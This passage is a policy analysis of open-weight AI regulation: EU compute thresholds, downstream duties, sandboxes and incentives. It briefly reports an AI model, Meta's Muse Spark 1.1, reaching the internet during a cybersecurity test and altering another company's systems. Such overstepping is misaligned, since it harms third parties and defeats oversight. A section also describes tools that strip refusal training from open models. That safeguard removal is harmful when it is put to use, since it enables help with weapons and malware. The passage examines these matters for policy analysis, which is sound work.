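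DeepSeek nevertheless raised the number of active parameters by about a third between V3 and V4-Pro and more than doubled the training text, so training compute roughly tripled. Cheap serving explains Kimi K3 even less well, because Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* contrasts these prices with R1's discount pricing.

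Better algorithms explain how a model below the threshold can be so capable, but not why its developer stopped there. Moonshot claims that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much improvement from a given amount of compute as K2 did. If that is right, a run of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP would match one of about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP at K2's efficiency. But Moonshot didn't use the gain to train the same model with less compute. It more than tripled the number of active parameters, as one would expect of a developer that always wants a better model.

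Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, even though their training runs are probably much smaller. Distillation may partly explain how they stay this close. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of training on millions of exchanges with advanced American models. *On Kimi K3* attributes part of K3's performance to distillation, but nowhere near all of it. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese developers advance simply by copying American models. However, Arena's leaderboard measures how good a model is, so a high score can't show how the model was developed.

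It is particularly hard to tell whether a laboratory used distillation to avoid a threshold. One that trains on another model's answers to save money declares the same total compute as one that does so to escape the EU's duties. The same is true of choosing a sparser model or a shorter run.

### Why the sample can't separate these explanations

Developers who are short of chips or want models that are cheaper to serve should train with less compute, but they have no reason to stop just under 10^25 FLOP. Only developers avoiding the threshold would, so in principle researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether models cluster just below it.

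The table has 11 models with a usable estimate, counting GLM-5.2 at its minimum and leaving out gpt-oss-120b, which has only an upper limit. Two of them, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are within 30% below the threshold, between 7 × 10^24 and 10^25. Suppose developers were not avoiding the threshold, and each model was equally likely to land anywhere between 10^24 and 10^26 on a logarithmic scale. That band covers about 8% of the scale, so the chance of at least two of the 11 models landing in it would be about one in five. The band of equal width on that scale just above the threshold is empty, which would happen by chance about 40% of the time.

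GLM-5.2 makes the result look more suspicious. Only a little training beyond GLM-5's main run would bring it to 7 × 10^24, which is in the band, and the chance of finding three or more models there is about 5%. That figure deserves little weight, because the 30% band is arbitrary and was chosen after seeing where the models fell. The models are also not independent. Developers copy one another's designs, train on similar amounts of text and have similar numbers of chips, so their compute totals would probably cluster somewhere even without a threshold.

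The estimates are also too rough for this test. Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but when Epoch AI checked this by estimating compute from the model's test scores, it got 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Guesses about architecture can be just as misleading. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot had not disclosed K3's active parameter count at launch. A commenter on *On Kimi K3* put it at about 65 billion. With that figure, K3 would have needed 26 trillion training tokens to cross the threshold instead of 16 trillion, and would have seemed much more likely to fall below it.

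The data are probably missing some models just above the threshold, where gaps matter most. A developer of such a model that hasn't notified the Commission has a reason not to publish its token count. A company that used smuggled chips would also have a reason not to describe its hardware in detail, and Axios reports that Chinese companies have obtained restricted NVIDIA chips through smuggling networks. If models above the threshold are more likely to be missing from the table, it will show a gap there even if no developer trained a smaller model to stay below it.

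Epoch's list of models up to mid-2025 includes six between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, among them Inflection-2, GLM-4 and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, which is some evidence against a gap just above the threshold. However, most of the six came out before the Act took effect, and most are closed. Epoch was looking for models above the threshold, so its list can't show whether there were unusually many just below. Even a few mistakes among the 22 models it couldn't confidently place below the threshold would greatly change the pattern near the threshold.

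The threshold has also not been a very reliable target. In spring 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons that many models probably exceeded it and that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He treated both as reasons to adjust the threshold and add capability tests, and did not accuse DeepSeek of avoiding the rules. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* said the Commission might raise or lower the threshold, and would very likely consider designating a model as popular as DeepSeek's regardless of its training compute. A developer of a prominent model could therefore give up capability to stay below 10^25 and still face the full duties, which makes avoidance less attractive.

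### Meta's decisions in Europe

Meta has reacted to EU regulation more openly than most developers, but its decisions don't follow the compute threshold. In July 2024 it said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. Press reports at the time linked this to data protection law and the use of Europeans' data for training, rather than to the AI Act. In the same month, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a text model trained with nearly four times the compute threshold, without excluding Europe.

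Two months later, the licence for Llama 3.2 withheld rights to its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU. The larger of these, with 90 billion parameters, was built on a text model with about 70 billion, whose main training run took around 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Adapting that model for images would have had to take more than half as much compute again for the total to reach the threshold. The exclusion did not cover the smaller text-only models in the same release. Meta evidently based the exclusion on the type of model rather than on training compute.

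The exclusion for Llama 4, released in April 2025, fits the same pattern. Both published models, Scout and Maverick, accept images and have 17 billion active parameters. Meta's model card lists about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick, which works out to 4.1 × 10^24 and 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Each model would have needed 98 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

The Llama 4 family also included a much larger model, Behemoth, which Meta announced but did not publish with the others. While Behemoth was still in training, Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta used it as a teacher for Maverick, and under the Commission's later guidelines a teacher's training compute doesn't count towards the student's total. So Meta published models below the threshold, one of which drew on an unpublished model above it. Nothing public shows that Meta held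 Behemoth back because of the threshold. Meta had presented it as part of the Llama 4 family, and press reports blamed its delay on disappointing performance. Still, this arrangement would appeal to a developer trying to avoid the EU's duties.

In July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the company wouldn't sign the Code of Practice because it created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. A year later, Soares still listed Meta as a non-signatory. The refusal is good evidence that Meta disliked the EU's safety commitments and might make it more plausible that Meta would keep a future open model below a threshold, but refusing to sign doesn't itself keep a model below one.

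Meta's later flagship models have been closed. Mark Zuckerberg signaled this change in July 2025, when he wrote that more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. The change was probably not a response to the Code, which Meta rejected the same month, because closing a model would not have freed Meta from the EU's safety duties. Meta also had commercial reasons for keeping its best work from competitors, who had learned a lot from Llama.

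Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model released in November 2024, also excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea. With 52 billion active parameters and 7 trillion training tokens, the model took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a quarter of the EU threshold. Tencent was therefore more likely worried about data protection, copyright or the AI Act's rules for smaller models than about the Act's extra duties for systemic risk.

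## Can duties depend on downstream use or on a sandbox trial?

Duties can depend on downstream use when the user is a firm that an authority can identify and fine. The AI Act already places such duties on a company that builds a hiring tool on an open model, but it does little about an attacker who runs the same weights in secret. A supervised trial can improve the decision about whether to publish a model, but it can't contain the model after publication. The EU's trials, called regulatory sandboxes, formally admit AI systems rather than models.

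Duties are hard to base on downstream use because the same weights serve every purpose. A hospital can download a model to summarise patient records on its own computers, and someone planning to break into that hospital can download the same model. The developer has to decide what to publish before it knows about either use, and afterwards it sees two downloads at most.

### One model, three uses

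A general-purpose model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP is below the EU threshold. If its developer published it in 2026 under a licence that qualifies as open source, and the Commission hasn't designated it, the developer owes only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The Act regulates models separately from AI systems, the working products that people build with models. Most duties for systems depend on what the system is for.

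Suppose a university laboratory fine-tunes the model to look for early signs of disease in old patient notes. Article 2 of the Act, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts systems and models specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The laboratory therefore has no duties under the Act for this tool, though data protection law still applies to the notes. It would lose the exemption if it sold the tool to hospitals for diagnosing patients. The original developer can't use the exemption because it built the model for general use.

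A software company fine-tunes the same model to rank job applicants. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligenţa Artificială intră într-o fază critică în Europa* lists filtering CVs among the uses that the Act treats as high-risk. The company therefore becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must test it, control the quality of its data and make human supervision possible. Employers who use the system have lighter duties. The Digital Omnibus postponed all these duties to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Publishing the hiring tool as open source wouldn't exempt the company, because the Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems.

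The hiring tool also creates work for the developer of the base model. Under Article 25, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the provider will get. The exemption for suppliers of open-source tools and components doesn't cover suppliers of general-purpose models. Read literally, this rule requires the developer to have a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk product on its weights, including companies it has never heard of. In practice, the hiring tool's provider would probably have to contact the developer, which might reply with a standard document. The article doesn't make clear whether that would be enough.

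If a developer sells a finished system, such as a chatbot, and another firm turns it into a high-risk system, that firm becomes the provider. The original developer must then share documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Article 25 contains no such exemption for model suppliers.

Finally, a criminal group downloads the model, removes its refusals and uses it to break into a hospital. Criminal law forbids the attack, but the AI Act adds almost nothing. The Act bans particular practices, such as social scoring, but not hacking. A group willing to commit this crime would also ignore any paperwork the Act required. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* lists cyber offences among the systemic risks that the AI Office will focus on, but the developer of this model doesn't have to assess them.

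| Use | Duties of the person or firm using the model | Duties of the original developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research tool | None under the Act while it serves only research | Copyright policy and training summary |
| Hiring system | High-risk duties for the software company, and lighter ones for employers, from 2 December 2027 | The same, plus a written agreement with the software company |
| Cyberattack | Criminal law, but no AI Act duty that would make a difference | Copyright policy and training summary |

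If the model had taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the developer would also have had to assess and reduce the risk of cyberattacks before publishing it. The compute threshold matters more for the cyberattack than for the bad hiring tool, because the Act covers the hiring tool in another way but covers the attack only through the developer's duties.

### What each kind of duty can reach

Lawmakers can scale developers' duties to what a model can do at release. This is the only approach that deals with secret attackers, because it doesn't depend on identifying them. It applies once, before publication, and imposes the same duties whether the model's users turn out to be mostly hospitals or mostly criminals.

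Duties that depend on use can still be enforced after people have copied the weights, because they don't rely on the developer controlling the copies. A labour inspector can examine a hiring tool whether the company rents its model or downloaded it years ago. The inspector needs only a company with an address and a publicly visible product. The Act exempts private individuals from the duties of deployers (those who use a system under their own authority) when the activity is purely personal.

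Basing duties on the size of a modification, as the Commission does with its one-third rule, covers firms that do a lot of further training but misses anyone who only removes a model's refusals.

Lawmakers can also assign duties by role, including to the firms that host models. The Act does little of this for published weights. It defines a distributor as someone who makes an AI *system* available, which doesn't obviously cover a site that stores model files. It also keeps the EU's general rules on online intermediaries, under which a host usually isn't liable for users' uploads until it learns they are illegal. A site can still remove a model's page or a tool for stripping safeguards, but it may choose not to. GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, bans material that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that someone could use to develop malware, because such code is useful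 for education and security.

Companies that run open models for paying customers can control how the models are used better than storage sites can, because they see the requests. They can filter requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. This could matter a lot for Kimi K3, which is too large for most people's own machines. A duty on these companies would still miss anyone who rents processors and installs the model themselves, because cloud companies don't normally read what customers run on rented processors. It would also achieve very little for models that fit on a laptop.

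### Removing safeguards in minutes

In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested the safeguards on open models. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the article as republished by The Irish Times, reports that the Financial Times used a free tool called Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. Altered models in the tests, including a version of Google's Gemma 3, responded to requests involving biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

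Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and downloads don't show criminal intent, since people also want unrestricted models for fiction or security work. The article doesn't report whether the dangerous answers were correct, or more useful than information available in a library. The test is strong evidence that refusals don't last in an open model, but weaker evidence about how much harm follows.

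Academic research had supported the same conclusion for years. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises experiments in which researchers removed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B with under $200 of compute, and that of other models with about a hundred examples. Another group removed protections from GPT-4, a closed model, through its fine-tuning service, where OpenAI could at least detect and stop such attacks.

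The speed with which refusal training can be removed now has legal consequences. In December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers systems for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification", if the provider hasn't put reasonable safeguards in place. Removing refusal training with a free tool takes ten minutes and very little effort, but it changes the weights and defeats the developer's main protection. Refusal training alone may therefore not be enough for an open image generator if "significant" refers to effort, though the developer is probably safe if it refers to the effect on the model.

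The regulation's preamble supports some leniency. When someone gets around a safeguard, it calls only for corrections that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, such as through an open-source release. The ban also applies to systems, so a developer that publishes weights without an interface may argue that the ban does not cover it.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which the preamble lists among possible safeguards, may last longer than refusal training. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model, and tools like Heretic remove the refusals. If the developer has filtered the data, such a tool has less to uncover, and an attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it. That takes more skill, though how much more depends on the subject and on how thorough the filtering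 was.

The Irish Times reports that OpenAI took this approach with its gpt-oss models. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the newspaper that the approach could leave a model "naive" and unable to notice when someone is using it for malicious purposes. His concern is reasonable for a model that runs behind a company's own service, where spotting bad intentions is useful. It matters less for downloaded weights, because an attacker would remove the model's refusals anyway.

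Filtering has other limits. A model with a search tool can look up some of what it never learned. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because attacking software takes largely the same knowledge as repairing it. And because filtering has to happen early, a developer that discovers a problem in a finished model may have to repeat much of the training.

### How the EU's sandboxes work

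A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product under an authority's supervision before putting it on the market. Under *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* (ai-act-law.eu), the company and the authority agree on a plan with safeguards and a time limit. The trial can cover development and training as well as testing, sometimes under real-world conditions. The authority gives guidance throughout and writes an exit report at the end. Other authorities must take that report "positively into account", but it does not certify the product.

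Any provider or prospective provider of an AI system can apply to enter a sandbox, alone or with a partner such as a future customer, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. The authority has three months to decide, and small firms normally pay nothing. Applicants must also show that their product isn't on the market yet or has changed substantially, which matters for open models. This condition comes from Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, which sets common rules for all member states, according to newmoney's *ΕΕ*.

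Sandbox participants must still follow the Act, and they remain liable for damage to other people. But authorities can't fine them for infringing the Act if they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. Article 59 also allows participants, under strict conditions, to reuse personal data collected for other purposes when they develop certain systems in the public interest.

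The 2026 Omnibus gave member states an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to have at least one sandbox running. It also allows the AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox for the systems the Office supervises, with priority for small and mid-sized companies. These systems are mainly products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, along with AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

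A model on its own doesn't fit the definition of what these sandboxes test. The developer of an open model could instead enter a chatbot built on it, and the trial would then examine the model as part of the chatbot. The scope of the protection from fines is less clear. The article refers to infringements of the whole regulation, which could include the duties attached to the model, but it was written for systems. A developer would want a written answer from the AI Office before relying on that protection.

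On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed common principles for sandboxes in all fields, and these allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*. The principles are a recommendation and don't add an exemption to the AI Act. At the proposal stage, Divissenko (2026) wrote in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* that the recommendation looked modest and non-binding, though he also saw it as a quiet attempt to simplify rules from the bottom up.

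The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) also warns that providers might choose less stringent sandboxes, because some national authorities will have fewer resources than others. Article 58 adds to the incentive, since taking part in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effects throughout the EU. For an open model, the consequences of a lenient trial would spread well beyond the country that ran it.

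### Testing a model before its weights go online

A useful trial for an open model would begin with hosted access, where the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and vetted testers send requests and report what they find. A second team would work on a copy of the model in a secure place, remove its refusals, fine-tune it for harmful tasks and measure what it can then do. The second team's results matter more for the decision to publish the weights. The testers should also run the best open models already available, to see what the new model adds.

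The developer can still act on the results by publishing as planned, retraining on cleaner data, releasing a smaller model or continuing to offer only hosted access. None of these options requires knowing who will download the weights.

Even a large trial can miss rare failures. Suppose testers run 60,000 sessions and see no dangerous result. A standard rule in statistics then gives, with 95% confidence,

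failure rate < 3 ÷ 60,000 = 1 in 20,000

If people later run ten million sessions a day, up to 500 a day could still go wrong. The rule also assumes the trial sessions resemble later ones, but attackers search for failures, so the true number could be higher.

Applying to a sandbox also takes time. The best open models are already about four months behind the best closed ones, so a developer that waited three months for a decision on its application, and could do nothing useful meanwhile, would fall about seven months behind. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 suggests how long a developer might wait voluntarily. Because the sandboxes are optional, a reckless developer wouldn't apply.

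After the model is published, the authority can suspend the sandbox testing or remove the developer from the programme, but neither step affects copies on other people's computers. The model would also be on the market by then, so it couldn't enter a sandbox again unless it had changed substantially. The hiring company could still enter one with its new product. In that case the sandbox would work much as its designers intended, because the authority would be dealing with an identifiable firm, a defined use and a system that the firm can switch off.

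### Staged release and tiered access

With staged release, the developer widens access over time, for example from selected testers to a public service and then to downloadable weights. The developer can stop at any stage before the last, and the approach works only if it is prepared to do so. If it will publish the weights on a fixed date regardless of the test results, the earlier stages give defenders some time to prepare but don't change what attackers eventually get.

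Toh and Jain propose something more permanent. They would sort AI systems (a term they use for models as well) into three tiers according to who may have them:

- AI for Learning covers deliberately limited systems for students and the public, with open weights and no need to register.
- AI for Exploration is for research and development. Users would register, and the stronger systems would require identity checks and monitoring. Some weights would be open and others available only to approved users.
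- Full-Scale Frontier AI would have no public weights. Vetted organisations would get access through a service that records their use and can cut them off.

Each system gets a score from 1 to 3 for capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and declared use and demonstrated safety (S). Its tier is the highest of the four:

tier = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A developer therefore can't lower a system's tier by describing it as educational. A school tutor that scores 3 on capability and 1 on everything else goes into the third tier. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to set the tiers and check developers' claims. They give no test scores or other numbers for the boundaries between tiers, so those bodies would have to define the boundaries themselves.

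One of their rules could have a much larger effect than they seem to intend. If testers show that a system's safeguards can be removed, the system either gets the narrowest access its tier permits or moves up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence. Given the Financial Times test, this rule would apply to a great many open models. If an authority always moved such systems up a tier, most open models in the middle tier would end up in the top one, where nobody may publish weights. The authority could avoid this by judging a model on what it can do without its refusals, regardless of whether they can be removed.

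| | Staged release | Sandbox trial | Tiered access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Developer | Developer and authority agree a plan | Independent body |
| Main question | Is it safe to widen access yet? | Does the product meet the rules? | Who should have this much capability? |
| Can the weights end up public? | Yes, at the last stage | Yes, after the trial | In the lower tiers only |
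| Control over published copies | None | None | None |

Tiered access would prevent more misuse than staged release if authorities could enforce it, but it would also have greater drawbacks. Hospitals and small laboratories that now run near-frontier models privately would have to ask for access and let someone record their use. Toh and Jain accept that their plan concentrates capability in fewer hands, that weights leak and that developers in some countries will publish regardless. They claim only that it would make the spread of frontier models slower and more expensive. Even one country could undo much of the benefit if it stayed outside the system and its laboratories kept publishing strong models.

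### Do the duties belong downstream?

The case for putting duties on downstream firms is strongest for ordinary products. The hiring company chooses the purpose, earns the money and can measure whether its tool rejects too many older applicants. The base model's developer can't do any of this for thousands of products it has never seen. A developer held legally responsible for all of them would have good reason to stop publishing weights. The downstream firm can't inspect training data it doesn't have, so it needs some help. The written agreements under Article 25 address that need, though awkwardly.

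The objection to downstream duties is that some users will never comply. How much this matters depends on which users cause the harm, and a high compliance rate is little guide to that. If 10,000 people and firms use one model and 9,990 of them obey the rules, downstream duties can reach 99.9% of the harm when it comes evenly from all users, as it might with carelessly used hiring tools, but they prevent none of it when it all comes from the other ten, as with deliberate attacks.

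Supporters of downstream duties can answer that criminal law deters some attackers and that most new technologies reach criminals as well as everyone else. That is a fair defence of publishing a model whose misuse would do limited damage, but a much weaker one for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties, since punishing the attacker doesn't undo the harm. Supporters can also point out that some developers, particularly abroad, won't comply either. But authorities have a better chance of reaching developers, because a few dozen of them can train models near the frontier, while millions of people can download one.

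Both kinds of duty are therefore useful, and lawmakers can divide them by type of harm. Downstream firms should answer for how they use a model in hiring, lending or medicine. Before publishing a model, developers should answer for severe harms that a hidden user could cause with it after removing its safeguards. The AI Act already comes fairly close to this division. Its weak point is the compute threshold, since a model as capable as GLM-5.2 can probably stay below it.

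## Can rules induce developers not to cross?

Rules can keep a developer below a compute threshold if the model it wants to train would need only slightly more compute than the threshold allows. They have little effect on a developer that wants ten times as much, or on a foreign developer that expects no enforcement. Lawmakers also shouldn't always want developers to stay below the threshold, because a developer that stops just short of it avoids the safety tests that apply above it.

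### Training, publishing and complying

Lawmakers may want to keep a developer from training a more dangerous model, to keep it from publishing the weights, or to make it test the model properly if it does publish. A rule that helps with one of these aims can interfere with another. Burdensome duties discourage large training runs, but they also push developers to stay below the threshold, where no testing is required. With lighter duties, more models get tested, but some of them will be larger than they would otherwise have been.

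The White House's decision not to test open-weight models is similarly self-defeating. Park, in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review*, points out that this leaves a gap for developers who publish their weights. An article in Tech Policy Press cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version. Doing so would exempt that version from the review, even though it would also make any fault permanent. The incentive to publish is presumably weak while the review is voluntary, but it would grow if Congress made testing compulsory and kept the exemption.

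The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down the models they host. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, supports the bill and notes that it would not cover open weights, since nobody can shut down other people's copies. The exemption is unavoidable, but it places a small burden on developers who keep their weights closed that those who publish them avoid.

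### What a change in compliance costs would do

In the earlier cost model, where a run at the EU threshold costs $15 million, a $5 million compliance cost deters developers from crossing if their preferred run is up to about 1.9 times the threshold. That limit falls to 1.6 times if compliance costs $2.5 million and rises to 2.4 times if it costs $10 million.

These movements are small relative to the changes in cost. The duties would hold back a developer that wants ten times the threshold only if they cost more than the $210 million it would lose by stopping. Few companies could pay that much, so for most the rule would amount to a ban.

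Cheaper compute has a surprisingly strong effect. If its price halves and compliance still costs $5 million, the range widens from 1.9 to 2.4 times the threshold, just as if the compliance cost had doubled. The rule also catches different companies:

| Price of a run at the threshold | Training budgets that stop at the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| $15 million | $15 million to $29 million |
| $7.5 million | $7.5 million to $18 million |

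A developer with a $20 million budget stops at the threshold in the first case and crosses it in the second. To avoid putting growing pressure on small developers, a regulator would have to lower compliance costs as compute gets cheaper, or raise the threshold.

The model also assumes that developers who cross the threshold obey the rules above it, but they could ignore them. If the fine is $15 million and a developer sees a one-in-ten chance of having to pay it, the expected fine is $1.5 million, well below the $5 million cost of complying. Only developers with preferred runs up to about 1.5 times the threshold would then stop at it, and the rest would cross and break the law. With these figures, complying costs less than the expected fine only if the chance of a fine is above one in three. This leaves out damage to the developer's reputation and the cost of an order to withdraw the model.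 So if few models stop at the threshold, the duties may be cheap, or developers may not expect enforcement.

### Which tools could change the choice?

Lawmakers can do more than set one line and one level of cost. The table lists the main alternatives.

| Tool | What the regulator must observe | How a developer could respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties phased in by steps | Training compute near each step | Stop just below the next step |
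| A line that moves with the frontier | Leading developers' training runs or test scores | Hold the model back until it drops out of scope |
| Designation below the line | What individual models can do | Publish fewer scores, or dispute the tests |
| Penalties tied to release | Who published the weights, and what testing they did first | Keep the model closed, or publish from abroad |
| Liability protection | Whether the developer met the conditions | Do the minimum that qualifies |
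| Government purchasing | Whether a product uses an approved model | Ignore the rule if it has few government customers |
| Subsidised evaluation | Whether the tests were any good, and what they cost | Claim money for tests it would have run anyway |

Suppose half of the $5 million in duties starts at the threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the other half at three times the threshold. The first step holds back developers whose preferred training run is between one and 1.6 times the threshold. The second holds back those who want between three and about four times the threshold, whom a single threshold wouldn't have affected. Steps therefore make the largest cutbacks smaller, but models would bunch at two points instead of one.

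Duties that increase gradually work better than duties that all apply at a single threshold. If their cost rises evenly from zero at the threshold to $5 million at three times the threshold, each additional 10^25 FLOP costs $17.5 million rather than $15 million, and a developer uses about 14% less training compute than it wanted. A developer that wanted to train at 1.9 times the threshold would train at about 1.6 times and take on some duties, whereas a single threshold would have led it to stop at 1.0 and take on none. A gradual increase also reduces the effect of measurement errors. Near the threshold, an error of 30%, which the Commission accepts, would change the cost of the duties by $0.75 million, compared with the full $5 million if they all applied at once.

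Many safety duties can't be imposed in part. A developer either reports an incident or doesn't, and a partial evaluation may miss the danger. So lawmakers would probably have to add whole duties one at a time, starting with cheap ones such as notifying the regulator and reserving outside audits for the largest models.

In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Mowshowitz argues that a model needs more regulation the more capable it is or the closer it is to the frontier. A threshold set relative to the best models follows this principle, but a developer can avoid the rule by waiting. If a rule covered models less than six months behind the closed frontier, the developer of an open model four months behind could hold it for two months and then publish it with no duties, giving defenders only two extra months.

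At least one company already releases open-weight models that lag behind closed ones by choice. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the best closed models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5, which came out two days later.

The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so a change could free developers from duties but not add any. Mowshowitz recounts that the first critic of the bill he saw conceded that it wouldn't kill open source, but called it awful because the regulator could change the thresholds. That complaint would be fairer against the EU, where the threshold can move in either direction.

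The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP weakens the incentive to stop there. If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance of designation anyway, stopping saves it an average of $2.5 million instead of $5 million, and the range in which stopping is worthwhile shrinks from 1.9 to 1.6 times the threshold. The power has this effect only if developers believe, before they train, that it might be used. The Commission hasn't publicly designated any open-weight model, so most developers probably put the chance close to zero.

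Open weights make designation easier in one respect, because the AI Office could test a model without asking anyone for access. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes how the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to its closed model Mythos. CEPS wants the AI Office to be able to test offensive cyber abilities itself instead of relying on what developers report. With an open model, the Office could start on the day of release. That would be too late to affect the release, but it could show the next developer that stopping below the threshold isn't a reliable way to avoid designation.

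**Penalties for release.** Publication is easy to observe, so a penalty for publishing weights is easier to enforce than one based on training compute. But a flat penalty applies equally to harmless and dangerous models, and many developers would sell access instead. A penalty for publishing without testing first is better targeted, since a developer can avoid it by testing the model, which is what the regulator wants.

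The size of the penalty also matters. Qiu and colleagues model a game in which developers are penalised for staying closed. They recommend scaling the penalty to features of the AI model such as its performance, because developers of strong models may otherwise treat it as a business expense. The same reasoning should apply to a penalty on untested release. Qiu and colleagues also note that companies may aim for a threshold even when the penalty is minimal, out of habit or because they expect competitors to meet it. Neither their formulas nor the cost model here includes this effect, so both may underestimate how many developers stop at a threshold.

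Liability protection could be the reward that matters most to open developers, because they face legal risk after publication. If that risk doubles the cost of crossing, protecting developers who meet set conditions could bring the range back from 2.4 to 1.9 times the threshold. The government pays nothing up front, but people harmed by the model may lose a claim for compensation.

Most of the public money spent on subsidising evaluation would go to developers who were going to cross anyway. Suppose there are 20 developers whose preferred runs are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between one and ten times the threshold. If the government pays half of the $5 million, about 16 of them cross and collect $39 million in total. Only one or two of the 16 would have stopped at the threshold without the subsidy, so each additional crossing costs about $28 million. The subsidy is poor value if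 the aim is only to stop bunching. It makes more sense as a way to pay for good tests, especially if the government chooses the testers.

Reserving government contracts for evaluated models works like a subsidy for developers who want the business. General funding for open models is riskier because it lets developers afford larger training runs but doesn't improve safety unless the funder also requires testing. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* describes a campaign for such funding, the ATOM Project, which seeks more investment in American open models.

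### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer (Manhattan Institute, October 2026), proposes protection from antitrust law as a reward for releasing open-weight models. Leading American laboratories want this protection so that they can work together on security threats, since antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A laboratory that claimed it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, and each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

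According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, an agreement among laboratories to slow development until safety research catches up could count as a restriction of output under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and existing statutes give only partial protection. An article in Lawfare suggests that this legal risk may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic's joint safety evaluation in 2025 covered only models they had already released.

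The memo's case for scheduled releases is mainly about competition with China. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5%. American releases are irregular, so a company can't plan a product around the next one. The laboratories withhold even their older models, partly because they fear that others will distill them.

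The proposal rewards release, so a laboratory that trained a smaller model, or decided that its weights were too dangerous to publish, would earn no protection. The protection itself could lead to restraint only if Congress wrote it broadly enough to cover agreements to slow down. The proposal doesn't take training compute into account, so it also wouldn't change the choice of a developer planning a run slightly above 10^25 FLOP.

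Whether a laboratory accepts depends on how much it values the protection. One that already planned regular open releases would give up almost nothing to get it. A laboratory that sells access to its best models would weigh the protection against lost sales, legal risk and easier distillation, and would probably try to meet the schedule with the weakest model that qualified.

Much would also depend on what happens when a model fails its evaluation. If the laboratory lost its protection, it would have a strong reason to press the evaluator to pass the model, and the evaluator would know how much the laboratory stood to lose. Letting the laboratory keep the protection and publish a weaker model would reduce that pressure.

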